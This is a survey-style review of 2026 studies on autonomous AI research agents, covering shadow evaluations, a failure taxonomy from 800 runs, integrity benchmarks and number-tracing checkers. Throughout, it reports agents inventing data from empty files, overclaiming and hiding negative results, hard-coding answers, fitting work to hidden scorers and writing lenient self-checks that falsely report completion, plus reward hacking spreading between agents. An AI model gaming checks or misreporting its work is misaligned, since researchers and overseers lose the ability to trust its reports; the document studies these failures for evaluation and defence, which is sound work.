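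The repeat makes it unlikely that a fault specific to OpenClaw explains the results. A harness designed for research might still do better, since both harnesses are general-purpose and the team spent less time adapting Codex. Turning on the model's reasoning had helped earlier. In pilot runs without it, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers that the team considered too poor to send to the experts. The team also had Claude Fable 5, a newer model, try to improve the harness, but this was less successful because the model made sweeping changes based on a single example.

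General-purpose harnesses are good enough for some long projects. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw with an older Claude model, and the agent built and released an iPhone app on its own. An app has to work and get through a known release process, but nobody could tell the research agents in advance what would make a good paper.

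### Newer models and other sciences

In August 2026 the team was planning further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was therefore no longer the newest model when the results came out. The team had been unable to test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company deliberately limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes a test in which agents also chose the question. Two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed five of the resulting papers twice each. Gemini gave an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and rated all five good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave an average of 4.1 and rated none suitable for a main conference.

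Both rated correctness fairly high (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) and novelty lower (3.0 and 2.2). In 19 of the 20 reviews, they said the main answer was partly predictable from the experiment's design, which limits how much anyone could learn by running it. As AI reviewers' opinions, these are weaker evidence than Africa's and Nguyen's, but they also suggest that agents find it easier to avoid errors than to find something worth knowing.

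*Real Science Is Harder Than Benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar evaluation, mainly outside AI research. Five AI research systems were given the topics of recently published studies, including machine learning on drug data and economic modelling, and experts compared the results with the originals. Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) report in *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* that none of the systems matched the scope or depth of the human work. Results varied between runs of the same system, and the reports contained severe hallucinations, gaps in their coverage of the literature and overconfident conclusions. The design is weaker than a shadow evaluation because the original papers were already public and the graders had not written them, but the systems still did poorly.

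Gulluoglu and colleagues, from the same research group, compared autonomous runs with projects that people led. One task was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. Kosmos worked for about eight hours and wrote a convincing report that claimed several major discoveries. But it had missed two important datasets and treated two nearly identical datasets as independent tests of its models. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 found reasonable datasets but never downloaded them.

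People then assembled and cleaned the data, with AI as a coding assistant. Their models reached a modest average AUC of about 0.63 on groups of patients left out of training. Even with the same cleaned data, Kosmos reached 0.51 and Claude about 0.45, so neither did meaningfully better than guessing. Gulluoglu and colleagues think the systems fell short because they tried too few types of model.

Another task was to extract drawings of molecules from scientific papers and convert them to text. Claude Code set up the software, managed a remote computer and ran the whole process from a plan that people had reviewed. The process misread the axis of a graph as a long chain of carbon atoms, and misread the letter K, which stood for equilibrium constants, as potassium. It also failed on very large molecules. An experienced chemist would have split these into pieces and recognised each one, but the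 agent never tried this.

An autonomous system beat the human expert only on the third task, in which Kosmos had to predict properties of possible drugs, such as solubility, from small datasets. The rank correlation between its solubility predictions and the measurements was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the expert's model. The instructions for this task named the measure of success, so Kosmos could score each of its attempts.

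## What went wrong in 800 research runs

A few runs can show how an agent fails, but measuring how often it fails takes many more. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 runs and counted the failures in them. AutoResearchEval, their collection, has 100 tasks from biology, chemistry, physics, geophysics, materials science, medicine and scientific computing. Eight agents attempted each task once. Six used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, each with a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two were GPT-5 mini in OpenAI's Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI.

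### How a paper becomes a task

A language model first breaks a published paper into seven parts: what the field believed (the premise), what that belief left unexplained (the tension), the motivation, the method, the experiment, the key claims and the conclusion. The agent receives only the premise and the tension, and has to choose its own method. In one task, the premise is that atoms move slowly through alloys made of many metals, and the tension is that zirconium atoms may move faster in some of them.

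Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 papers. They dropped papers that relied only on wet-lab experiments, had no public data or needed only a single look-up, and ended up with 100 tasks. Seventy are open-ended. The other 30 are verifiable and follow the method of *NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to beat the best published result on a dataset. A hidden program scores the agent's predictions, and the agent can submit more than once.

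Each run lasted up to four hours and took 92 steps on average. On the open-ended tasks, the agents could search the web, and several found the paper behind their task. One agent wrote that it had found "the actual source paper", called the design replicable, and then measured something else. Its conclusion still matched the published one, and an automatic scorer gave it full marks. Matching the original paper's conclusion is therefore weak evidence of discovery here, and Fei and colleagues focus on how the agents worked.

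### Experts, an AI judge and kappa

Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and wrote down what had gone wrong. They grouped and regrouped these observations until further runs produced no new kinds of failure. They ended up with 45 failure patterns, each with one of four underlying causes. Most patterns also belong to a particular stage of research. Three experts then labelled 50 runs independently, refining the definitions over five rounds until they largely agreed.

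Labelling all 800 runs by hand would have cost too much, so an agent based on Claude Opus 5 did it. This judge could open every file from a run, rerun calculations, and read the scoring program and the correct answers where these existed. It wrote a long list of problems, each with evidence such as a line number or an exact value. A second pass matched each problem to one of the 45 patterns, or to none.

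Fei and colleagues compared the judge's labels with the experts' on the same 50 runs. For each run and each pattern, the question is whether the failure occurred, and the judge and the experts gave the same answer 92.1% of the time. That figure needs a correction, because most patterns are absent from most runs, so two people who ticked boxes at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

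κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side ticks a box. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.75, while the experts' kappa with one another was 0.85. With pₒ at 0.921, the judge's kappa implies a pₑ of about 0.68, since (0.921 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) is about 0.75.

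A simpler judge, which read only the transcript and answered in one go, had a kappa of 0.53. It found 64% of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 81% for the full judge. The full judge's access to the files probably explains much of the improvement, although it also followed a longer and stricter procedure.

The final counts may be too high. The published agreement figures imply that, in a sample of 50 runs chosen to represent all 800, the experts marked about 11 patterns per run and the judge about 10. Across all 800 runs, the judge averaged 16. A representative sample should not differ this much from the whole, and the reason is unclear. The judge also normally had to list at least 28 problems per run. If it listed fewer, a program rejected the analysis and asked for at least five more than before. Not every listed problem became a failure in the final count, but the quota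 probably led the judge to report more faults than it otherwise would have.

### Shares and rates

The judge recorded 12,712 failures, counting each pattern at most once per run. Fei and colleagues report some results as a share of all failures and others as a rate, the percentage of runs in which a pattern occurred. For example, the most common pattern has a rate of 82.5% (660 of 800 runs) but a share of only 5.2% (660 of 12,712 failures).

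| Cause | Share of all failures | Patterns | Commonest pattern | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts and concealment | 33.5% | 13 | Overclaiming and hiding negative results | 78.1% |
| Ungrounded claims | 31.0% | 12 | Conclusion does not follow from the work | 77.5% |
| Shallow thinking | 27.6% | 13 | Serious flaw found but not acted on | 82.5% |
| Engineering faults | 7.9% | 7 | Code errors and unstable calculations | 25.8% |

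One engineering pattern alone affected a quarter of the runs, so the 7.9% in the last row is not the share of runs with engineering faults. The shares also depend on how finely the experts divided each cause, and they divided engineering into only seven patterns. Even so, engineering patterns were less common individually, occurring in 143 runs on average, compared with an average of at least 270 for the patterns under each of the other causes.

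An ungrounded claim is one that the run's own files do not support. In one report, GPT-5 mini wrote that removing half of a neural network's connections cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file gave 1,191.4 for both the full and the reduced network, and the agent had halved the number while writing the report.

Shortcuts often took the form of circular tests, which could only come out one way. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated farmers selling through private buyers or cooperatives, and found that cooperatives included more farmers after setting contract stability at 0.35 for private buyers and 0.75 for cooperatives. Presentation can also conceal a poor result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro advertised a "9.8× improvement" in an object detector whose accuracy score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15, but a usable detector needs well over 0.5.

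Shallow thinking includes accepting a strange result without question. MiniMax-M3's model of a battery implied that a published diagnostic method could not work because of a tenfold error in the model's units, but the agent reported the contradiction as "a critical finding". Engineering faults can ruin good work. Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out a sound chemistry study but left two pairs of brackets out of the results file, so the scoring program could not read it.

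### Flaws found but not acted on

In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw during its self-review and then reported the conclusion anyway. In one such run, Claude Opus 4.8 simulated how strongly a chemical system favours one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It found a clear preference, and none in a control. The agent called the effect "robust" in its conclusion, even though it had noted in its review that the way it generated the data forced the control to give exactly zero. It had also noted that individual energies varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole, several times the reported effect of 2.0, and that one random seed had reversed the result.

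In a study of heating and cooling demand, an agent reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had hardly learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, on a scale where a model that always predicts the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, and the agent knew that values above 0.6 were typical. In its review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4%. Retraining the network or adding a trivial baseline would have taken very little work.

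The automatic scorer missed all this and gave the mirror-image study full marks, and someone who read only the conclusions would miss it too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a similar effect in 117 machine-written computer science papers. When reviewers judged only the text, the best agent's papers matched the average human submission to a leading conference, but scores dropped sharply once reviewers could inspect the files.

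The 82.5% needs careful reading, however, because the agents' instructions encouraged this behaviour. They told the agent to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer, add a section naming "the single weakest point", and state what evidence would change the verdict. They did not tell it to fix the weakness, yet the judge's rules count a named but uncorrected flaw as a failure. An agent that followed the instructions exactly was therefore likely to fail. The instructions did ask for an honestly hedged conclusion where the evidence was weak, so the agents have less excuse for using the word "robust" than for leaving out the missing experiments.

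A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because an agent that finds fewer flaws has fewer to ignore. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 60%, but the judge marked its self-review as superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8.

Agents respond to reviews when revision is part of the task. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a reviewer reran the code behind five drafts and raised 40 points. The agents adopted 29 fully and 11 partly. They added conditions they had planned but left out, and one agent changed its main result to "not established". Nobody reviewed the final versions, so it is unclear how many problems the revisions solved. In the six-day test, agents responded to reviews mostly by adding caveats.

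The outside signal may be what matters, since Ding and colleagues conclude from earlier research that self-correction is unreliable without one. But a reviewer who sees only the paper can miss what was left out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Agents in AutoResearchEval left out critical limitations in 62% of runs, and a reviewer would often need the logs to notice.

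### Two runs in detail

The first case concerns a task in which the agent had to learn from examples how to solve differential equations, and then predict solutions for new inputs. For one equation, the notes supplied with the task mentioned that the exact solution was

u(x) = sin(πx)

The agent checked that this formula equals zero at x = −1 and x = 1, as the problem required. It then submitted the formula's values at the test points, and its error was close to zero. It never opened the training data or fitted a model. On a second equation, it again used a known exact solution instead of the data.

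The agent's answer was correct, and a mathematician who needed only the solution would have done the same. But the task was to show that a method can learn solutions from data, which matters for equations that nobody can solve exactly, and the agent's program would be useless for those. Fei and colleagues classed the run as invalid. The task was also partly at fault, because its notes contained the answer and so it could not measure learning.

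Other agents went further to get a good score. One had to search for a good error-correction scheme for a quantum computer. Its program printed a stored answer by default and ran a real search only if the user changed a setting. Another, working on detecting network attacks, sent the scoring program 128 submissions with different thresholds and kept those that did best on the hidden test data.

In the second case, which involved no cheating, the agent had to recover unknown physical quantities from data in six sub-problems. Its overall score was the average amount by which it beat (+) or fell short of (−) the published method across the six. By the fourth attempt, its result on Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through a porous material, was far behind the rest. The agent called this "the dominant" problem, made one unsuccessful attempt to improve it, and then went back to a sub-problem on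 which it was already ahead.

| Sub-problem (name in the agent's log) | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Attempt 4 with the worst score halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1dkdv | +0.93 | +0.93 | +0.93 |
| 2dns | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2dtf | −2.38 | −2.38 | −2.38 |
| 2drdk | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2drddu | +0.38 | +0.79 | +0.38 |
| 2ddf (Darcy flow) | −12.10 | −12.10 | −6.05 |
| **Average** | **−2.03** | **−1.96** | **−1.02** |

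The agent more than doubled its score on 2drddu, but this raised the average by only 0.07. Halving the deficit on Darcy flow would have raised it by 1.01. Two attempts after the fifth changed nothing.

The agent gave up on Darcy flow because it believed the limited data made a much better result impossible. Nobody has tested this, and earlier attempts had improved the score from −56.5 to −15.7 and then to −12.1. The agent made a clearer mistake on 2dtf. Its log lists this sub-problem among five wins out of six, although the score was −2.38 from the first attempt to the last. Matching the published method there would have raised the average score by 0.40.

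### Which failures depend on the model

Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures, at 14 per run, and Qwen3.7-Max the most, at 18. This gap is modest, but the systems differ much more on individual failure patterns. Each system made 100 runs, so the numbers below are also percentages.

| Pattern | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 3 (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5) | 36 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Invented or untraceable sources | 13 (GLM-5.2) | 61 (GPT-5 mini) |
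| Broken or missing output files | 8 (Opus 4.8) | 54 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Conclusion does not follow from the work | 72 (GLM-5.2) | 81 (three systems) |
| Unsuitable measure of success | 64 (Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 74 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Circular tests and other shortcuts | 64 (GLM-5.2) | 74 (MiniMax-M3, Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

A model that rarely invents results can still often invent methods or citations. GPT-5 mini invented results in only six runs, but made up methods or citations in 66. It also gave up early in 44 runs, which may have given it fewer chances to invent results.

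The last three rows hardly vary between systems. The rates of circular tests span 10 percentage points, less than the spread of about 13 that chance alone would typically produce if all eight systems had the same true rate. Fei and colleagues infer that stronger models are unlikely to remove this kind of failure. However, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* reports a large difference between two coding agents, with papers contradicting the files in 5% of cases for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code.

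### Do agents lack a loop of checking and revising?

Fei and colleagues trace the three largest causes to current agents' lack of a "metacognitive loop". Human researchers, they argue, compare results with claims, change the plan when something does not hold up, and ask whether the approach was sound. Because the same patterns recur in all eight systems, Fei and colleagues attribute the problem to the models rather than to any one harness.

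The runs suggest that agents often act on a score or another reviewer's findings, but much less often on criticism they have written themselves. The agent in the Darcy case, for example, made seven attempts in response to scores. In many runs, the agent had already created the file that contradicted its report, so it would have needed no new ability to compare the two.

No model ran in more than one harness, so the study can't show whether the model or the harness is responsible for the results of GPT-5 mini or Gemini. All the agents also had to review their own work in the same way, at the end of the run. A harness could block a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws it found in its review, but Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether such measures would help.

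Some of the uniformity may come from the tasks. They excluded wet-lab studies, in which a physical measurement could have corrected the agent, but still included some questions that depend on physical evidence. One task was to explain how zinc drives tumour growth, which an agent with four hours and a computer can do little more than simulate. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran its simulation with a normal zinc level at least 20 times below the range it had just quoted, then reported an enormous rise in cancer cells. The wrong level was the agent's own mistake, but the reliance on invented data was harder to avoid, particularly as the instructions called for a finding "that resolves the open question".

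The label for an unsuitable measure, which applies to 68% of runs, can also be unfair. The agents' instructions told them to use the same quantity as the original paper, but the description of a task on small businesses did not say what that was. Claude Sonnet 5 compared how many firms of different sizes had adopted digital technology, and the run counted as a failure because the paper had reported a prediction error.

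The judge's reliability matters most for the central claim. Fei and colleagues do not report how well the judge agreed with the experts on each pattern or cause. They say that patterns involving the agent's reasoning are harder to label than those that leave a contradictory file. They also say they are less confident in the rates for shallow thinking, the group that includes the most common pattern.

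No one scored human papers in the same way either, so the study cannot show that people do better. The nearest comparison is *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published papers about AI. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Experts examined 316 of these findings and confirmed 83%. In a separate test, GPT-5 found only 60% of planted errors, so the real number of mistakes per paper may be higher.

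These 4.66 mistakes are not comparable with the 16 failures per run in AutoResearchEval. The checker read only the papers, ignored matters of judgment such as the choice of experiment, and did not have to report a minimum number of problems. A fair test would give Fei and colleagues' judge the code, data and drafts behind the original human papers, with the same minimum of 28 problems. Human researchers also overclaim and leave out failed experiments, and the judge might find many instances of both.

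### Why the six-day test found so little reward hacking

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their six-day test, but shortcuts and concealment are the largest category of failure in AutoResearchEval. The choice of model does not explain the difference, because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. In AutoResearchEval, it overclaimed in 86 of its 100 runs, more than any other system except Gemini 3.5 Flash.

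Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more attractive conclusion. Fei and colleagues' category also includes circular tests, unsuitable measures, statistical mistakes and hypotheses that cannot fail, all of which can occur without any intention to mislead. Under this broader definition, the six-day papers would also have failures, such as the possibly circular measure in the personas paper. Kirgis and colleagues treated such faults as poor judgment.

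In 81 of the 800 runs, the agent fitted its work to the scorer or leaked test data, the pattern closest to reward hacking in the usual sense. If all 81 were among the 240 runs on verifiable tasks, about a third of those runs were affected. In the six-day test, the only automatic scores were AI reviewers' ratings of the drafts. An agent could have tried to raise these ratings with false claims, but it had no hidden test data to fit its work to. The test also had only three runs, and a failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of not appearing in any of three.

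The agents in the six-day test also had more checks and more time. The main agents caught their subagents' invented results and kept them out of the papers. The personas agent had time for a late experiment, impossible under a four-hour limit, that overturned its main claim.

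## False and misattributed results in agents' reports

Almost a third of all failures in the 800-run study were claims that the run's own files did not support. Four other studies from 2026 look more closely at how agents' reports differ from their work. SciIntegrity-Bench (Yang and colleagues, 2026) set tasks meant to have no honest solution. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had agents write follow-ups to scientists' papers, and *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced individual numbers in those follow-ups back to the agents' files. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) compared agents' explanations with their own data.

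These studies document four kinds of error, and each needs a different check.

| Error | Example | Check that exposes it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number that was never produced | A bearing temperature of 62.3°C from a data file with no rows | Open the data file | Yang and colleagues |
| A real number attached to the wrong experiment | A score of 0.9992 for a new method, which the agent had measured for the baseline | Trace the number to its run | Alfaqeeh and colleagues |
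| A method described but not run | A term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied | Compare the paper with the code | Alfaqeeh and colleagues |
| A correct result with a wrong explanation | Two kinds of particle told apart for a reason that the agent's own table contradicts | Test the explanation under other conditions | Eulig |

### Reports written from empty files

Each of the 33 tasks in SciIntegrity-Bench contains a trap, such as missing data, an unavailable tool or a laboratory notebook with gaps. The correct response is usually to stop and explain the problem. Seven models each attempted every task once, and Yang and colleagues labelled the 231 results by hand. They found clear misconduct in 36 runs (16%). Their headline figure of 34% also includes 43 runs with poor methods but no misconduct.

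Some tasks do have an honest solution, such as one that asks the agent to choose four of 20 benchmarks and train a model on each. In 42 runs designed to tempt agents into the best-known forms of cheating, none misused test data or picked flattering metrics.

The agents did much worse on the tasks with missing data. One file contained nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, named four machines that were not in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule. In a chemistry task, Kimi 2.5 Pro had to turn an incomplete notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. It filled the gaps with its own centrifuge speed and solvents and attributed them to the literature. A wrong temperature in such a procedure could cause an accident.

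The agents' instructions forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, which made honesty difficult. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the three missing-data tasks with and without these instructions, three times per model.

| Outcome | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57%) | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| Agent did not disclose this | 13 of 63 (21%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |

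Removing the pressure made agents much more open about inventing data, but no less likely to do it. The researchers write that every model invented data in all three tasks, although by their own counts this happened in just over half of the runs. Agents also often mentioned a limitation in one section but left the findings and recommendations unchanged, which made the disclosure less useful.

Each trap had three tasks, so the rates for individual traps are rough. Nobody measured whether different people would have assigned the same labels. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

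### 135 papers and 114 integrity failures

*Into the Unknown* tests agents on feasible research that nobody has done yet. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One follow-up is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also helped write the conditions for success and for honest reporting, all of which the agents received in advance.

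Nine agents attempted each follow-up. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the harness restarted it to assess its own work, for up to five rounds. GPT-6-Astra then judged each of the 135 submissions four times.

No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6-Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the files, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as if the program had computed them.

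The check is strict. A submission had to meet every criterion, about 18 on average, so one with an independent 95% chance of meeting each would pass only about 40% of the time. But strictness does not explain the weaker agents' results. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the criteria, the six weakest agents still passed on no papers, while GPT-6-Astra passed on 13.

Some false claims began as ordinary programming mistakes. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It wrote a completion checker that used the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58. In 34, the agent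 noticed an unmet requirement and recorded it or worked around it instead of fixing it, much as agents did in the 800-run study.

Since GPT-6-Astra was both the official judge and the most successful agent, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' work, so the ranking of developers looks more reliable than the pass rate. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to show favouritism.

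The 84% failure rate is close to a 2025 figure from MLR-Bench, a test with 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks, where about 80% of inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid results. The two tests use different models, tasks and standards, so the similar figures do not show a lack of progress. By late 2026 the best agent could pass a demanding check on most of its papers. Researchers had also begun to separate invented numbers from misplaced ones, which the 80% figure combines.

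### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues selected 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and searched the agents' files for their sources. Excluding settings and other numbers that were not results left 211. Of these, 158 matched the right source, 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and six had no source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so it overstates how often agents' numbers are correct. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values attributed to the wrong thing.

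Several of these mistakes look like careless copying. One paper reported the result from a single random seed as the average of three, and another reported a standard deviation as an error rate. The six numbers without a source may not have been made up, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from another paper.

The 81% is weaker evidence than it appears because the files contain so many numbers. When the researchers slightly altered the last digits of reported values, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore often look like a real one reported in the wrong place. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit, and the only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which may be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues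 say that only a few cases involved matches to unrelated lines like this, so misattribution is probably common, but its exact share is uncertain.

Copying errors and invented results need different remedies. Better record-keeping can prevent an agent from copying the wrong row of a table, but an agent that invents results needs different training or an outside check.

### Correct results with wrong explanations

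An agent's explanation can be wrong even when every number in its report is accurate. Eulig gave agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Electrons and muons, their heavier relatives, produce light as they pass through the ice. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times at the detector can distinguish the two particles.

One measure that works is the fraction of photons that arrive soon after the first one:

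f(W) = (photons that arrive less than W after the first) / (all photons)

When W is one nanosecond and the particle passes 10 metres from the detector, the fraction is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Light from muons arrives with a sharp front, while light from electrons is more spread out.

Three of the five agents that received no hints defined the window as the first 20–25% of each event's total duration. At 10 metres this also separated the particles, but the value was higher for electrons (0.92) than for muons (0.69). The agents concluded that electron light has the sharper front, when in fact muon light does. A typical electron event contained about eight times as many photons as a muon event, and a few late photons stretched its duration. For example, if late photons stretch an event from 40 to 200 nanoseconds, the first quarter grows from 10 to 50 nanoseconds and captures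 most of the light. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

Eulig planted a false statement in another agent's instructions, and the agent rejected it because the data contradicted it. But the agent then made a careless claim of its own. It chose a different measure, the standard deviation of the arrival times, and argued that a muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. The measure did work at 20 and 25 metres, so someone who checked only those results would have found nothing wrong.

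Eulig found this fault in seven of 28 runs: four of 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. None of the seven agents given the right formula made the mistake. These results come from one simulation with older models, and one person classified the runs, so they show that the fault occurs but do not give a general rate.

A wrong explanation does the most damage when someone relies on it under new conditions. Eulig therefore proposes turning each explanation into a prediction and testing it at a distance the agent had not used to support it. This test exposed four of the seven cases. Exposing the other three required a comparison with the correct measure, which nobody would have in a real search for something new. Both checks came after the runs, so their success rate on new cases is unknown, and an explanation can pass both and still be wrong.

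### What the text leaves out

ResearchArena, the test in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviews of the same papers with and without access to their files. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient service from the six-day test, scored the text of 117 papers. The three agents that wrote the papers then reviewed all of them with access to the code and results. Two of the researchers also inspected every paper and its files.

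| Agent | Score from text alone (0–10) | Score with files | Papers that contradicted their files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code's papers scored well above Codex's when judged on text alone, although they contradicted their own files about six times as often. When the files were also available, the lead almost disappeared. Many of Codex's papers, however, were small pilot studies that could not support a firm conclusion. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

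The files may not account for the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. Even on human-written papers, the text-only service scored accepted conference papers an average of only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points for human reviewers. It also rewarded plausible ideas, polished writing and negative results that looked honest, without checking the experiments.

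Human authors also omit many details. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) examined 8,921 details that experts considered necessary for reproducing a set of machine-learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Readers are therefore used to gaps, and nothing in the text looks unusual if a paper reports 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, as in one of the follow-up papers.

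### Checking claims against the files

One remedy is a gate that blocks any claim without a logged result, as in EviBound, a 2025 proposal. According to Yang and colleagues, nobody has yet verified at scale that such measures work. A gate should stop a report based on an empty file if the agent cannot log invented data as a result. It will not stop misattribution if it only checks that a number exists. In the hand-labelled samples, a simple search for the reported value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

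Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It contains no language model and works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file.
3. It repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if none of them scores as high.

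The score in the second step is

score = shared / (√total × √claim)

"Claim" is the count of distinct meaningful words around the number in the paper, "shared" is how many of them also appear in the file's labels, and "total" is the count of distinct words across both. If a sentence has six such words and a file entry has four, with three in common, the total is seven and the score is 3 / (√7 × √6), or about 0.46. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

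The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were correct. But it recognises only about a third of the correct numbers in a typical paper, and most of the numbers it does not certify are also correct. A failed check is therefore a reason for a person to review the result, but it is not evidence of misconduct.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 95% of the correct numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the checker accepted seven of the unsupported ones. Of 129 results assessed by both methods, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct. Requiring both to accept a result is therefore safer than relying on either alone.

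The checker also raised doubts about Claude Opus 5.5, which had done well with the official judge. It certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the judge gave the two agents similar integrity scores. The judge examined only a few headline numbers per paper, and Opus 5.5 usually got those right. Some of its other numbers were correct but appeared in sentences too crowded for the checker to handle, while others weren't in any file. Nobody has hand-labelled enough of these numbers to know how many were wrong.

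These errors may be easier to prevent than to detect. If a program inserts numbers into the paper directly from labelled result files, the agent has fewer chances to copy the wrong one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this method to remove most of the misattribution they found, but they did not test it. Schmidgall's extension of Co-Scientist already compares the numbers in a draft with the logs. This check, combined with training against fabrication, greatly reduced invented results.

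All these methods need the files, but most of the systems Ding and colleagues examined came without seeds or logs. Tracing a number also cannot show that the experiment was sound, that the agent used the method it described or that its explanation is right. Asking the agent to recheck its own work is a poor substitute. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system that revises its own output now relies on an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source.

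### Agents that check one another

Another agent could provide the outside check. In the six-day test, the main agents caught all five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results. But 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents suggest that reward hacking can also spread from one agent to another (Sumer Vaid, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, November 2026).

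Among agents that seldom cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others.

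## A community of 936 research agents

Vaid put agents into situations designed to show whether cheating spreads. *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes what agents did when given something closer to a scientific community. For twelve weeks, from mid-August to November 2026, 936 agents in 35 laboratories read papers, ran experiments and posted their results on a shared preprint server, a site for papers that no journal has reviewed yet. The project's leaders work at alphaXiv, a company that runs a platform for discussing research papers.

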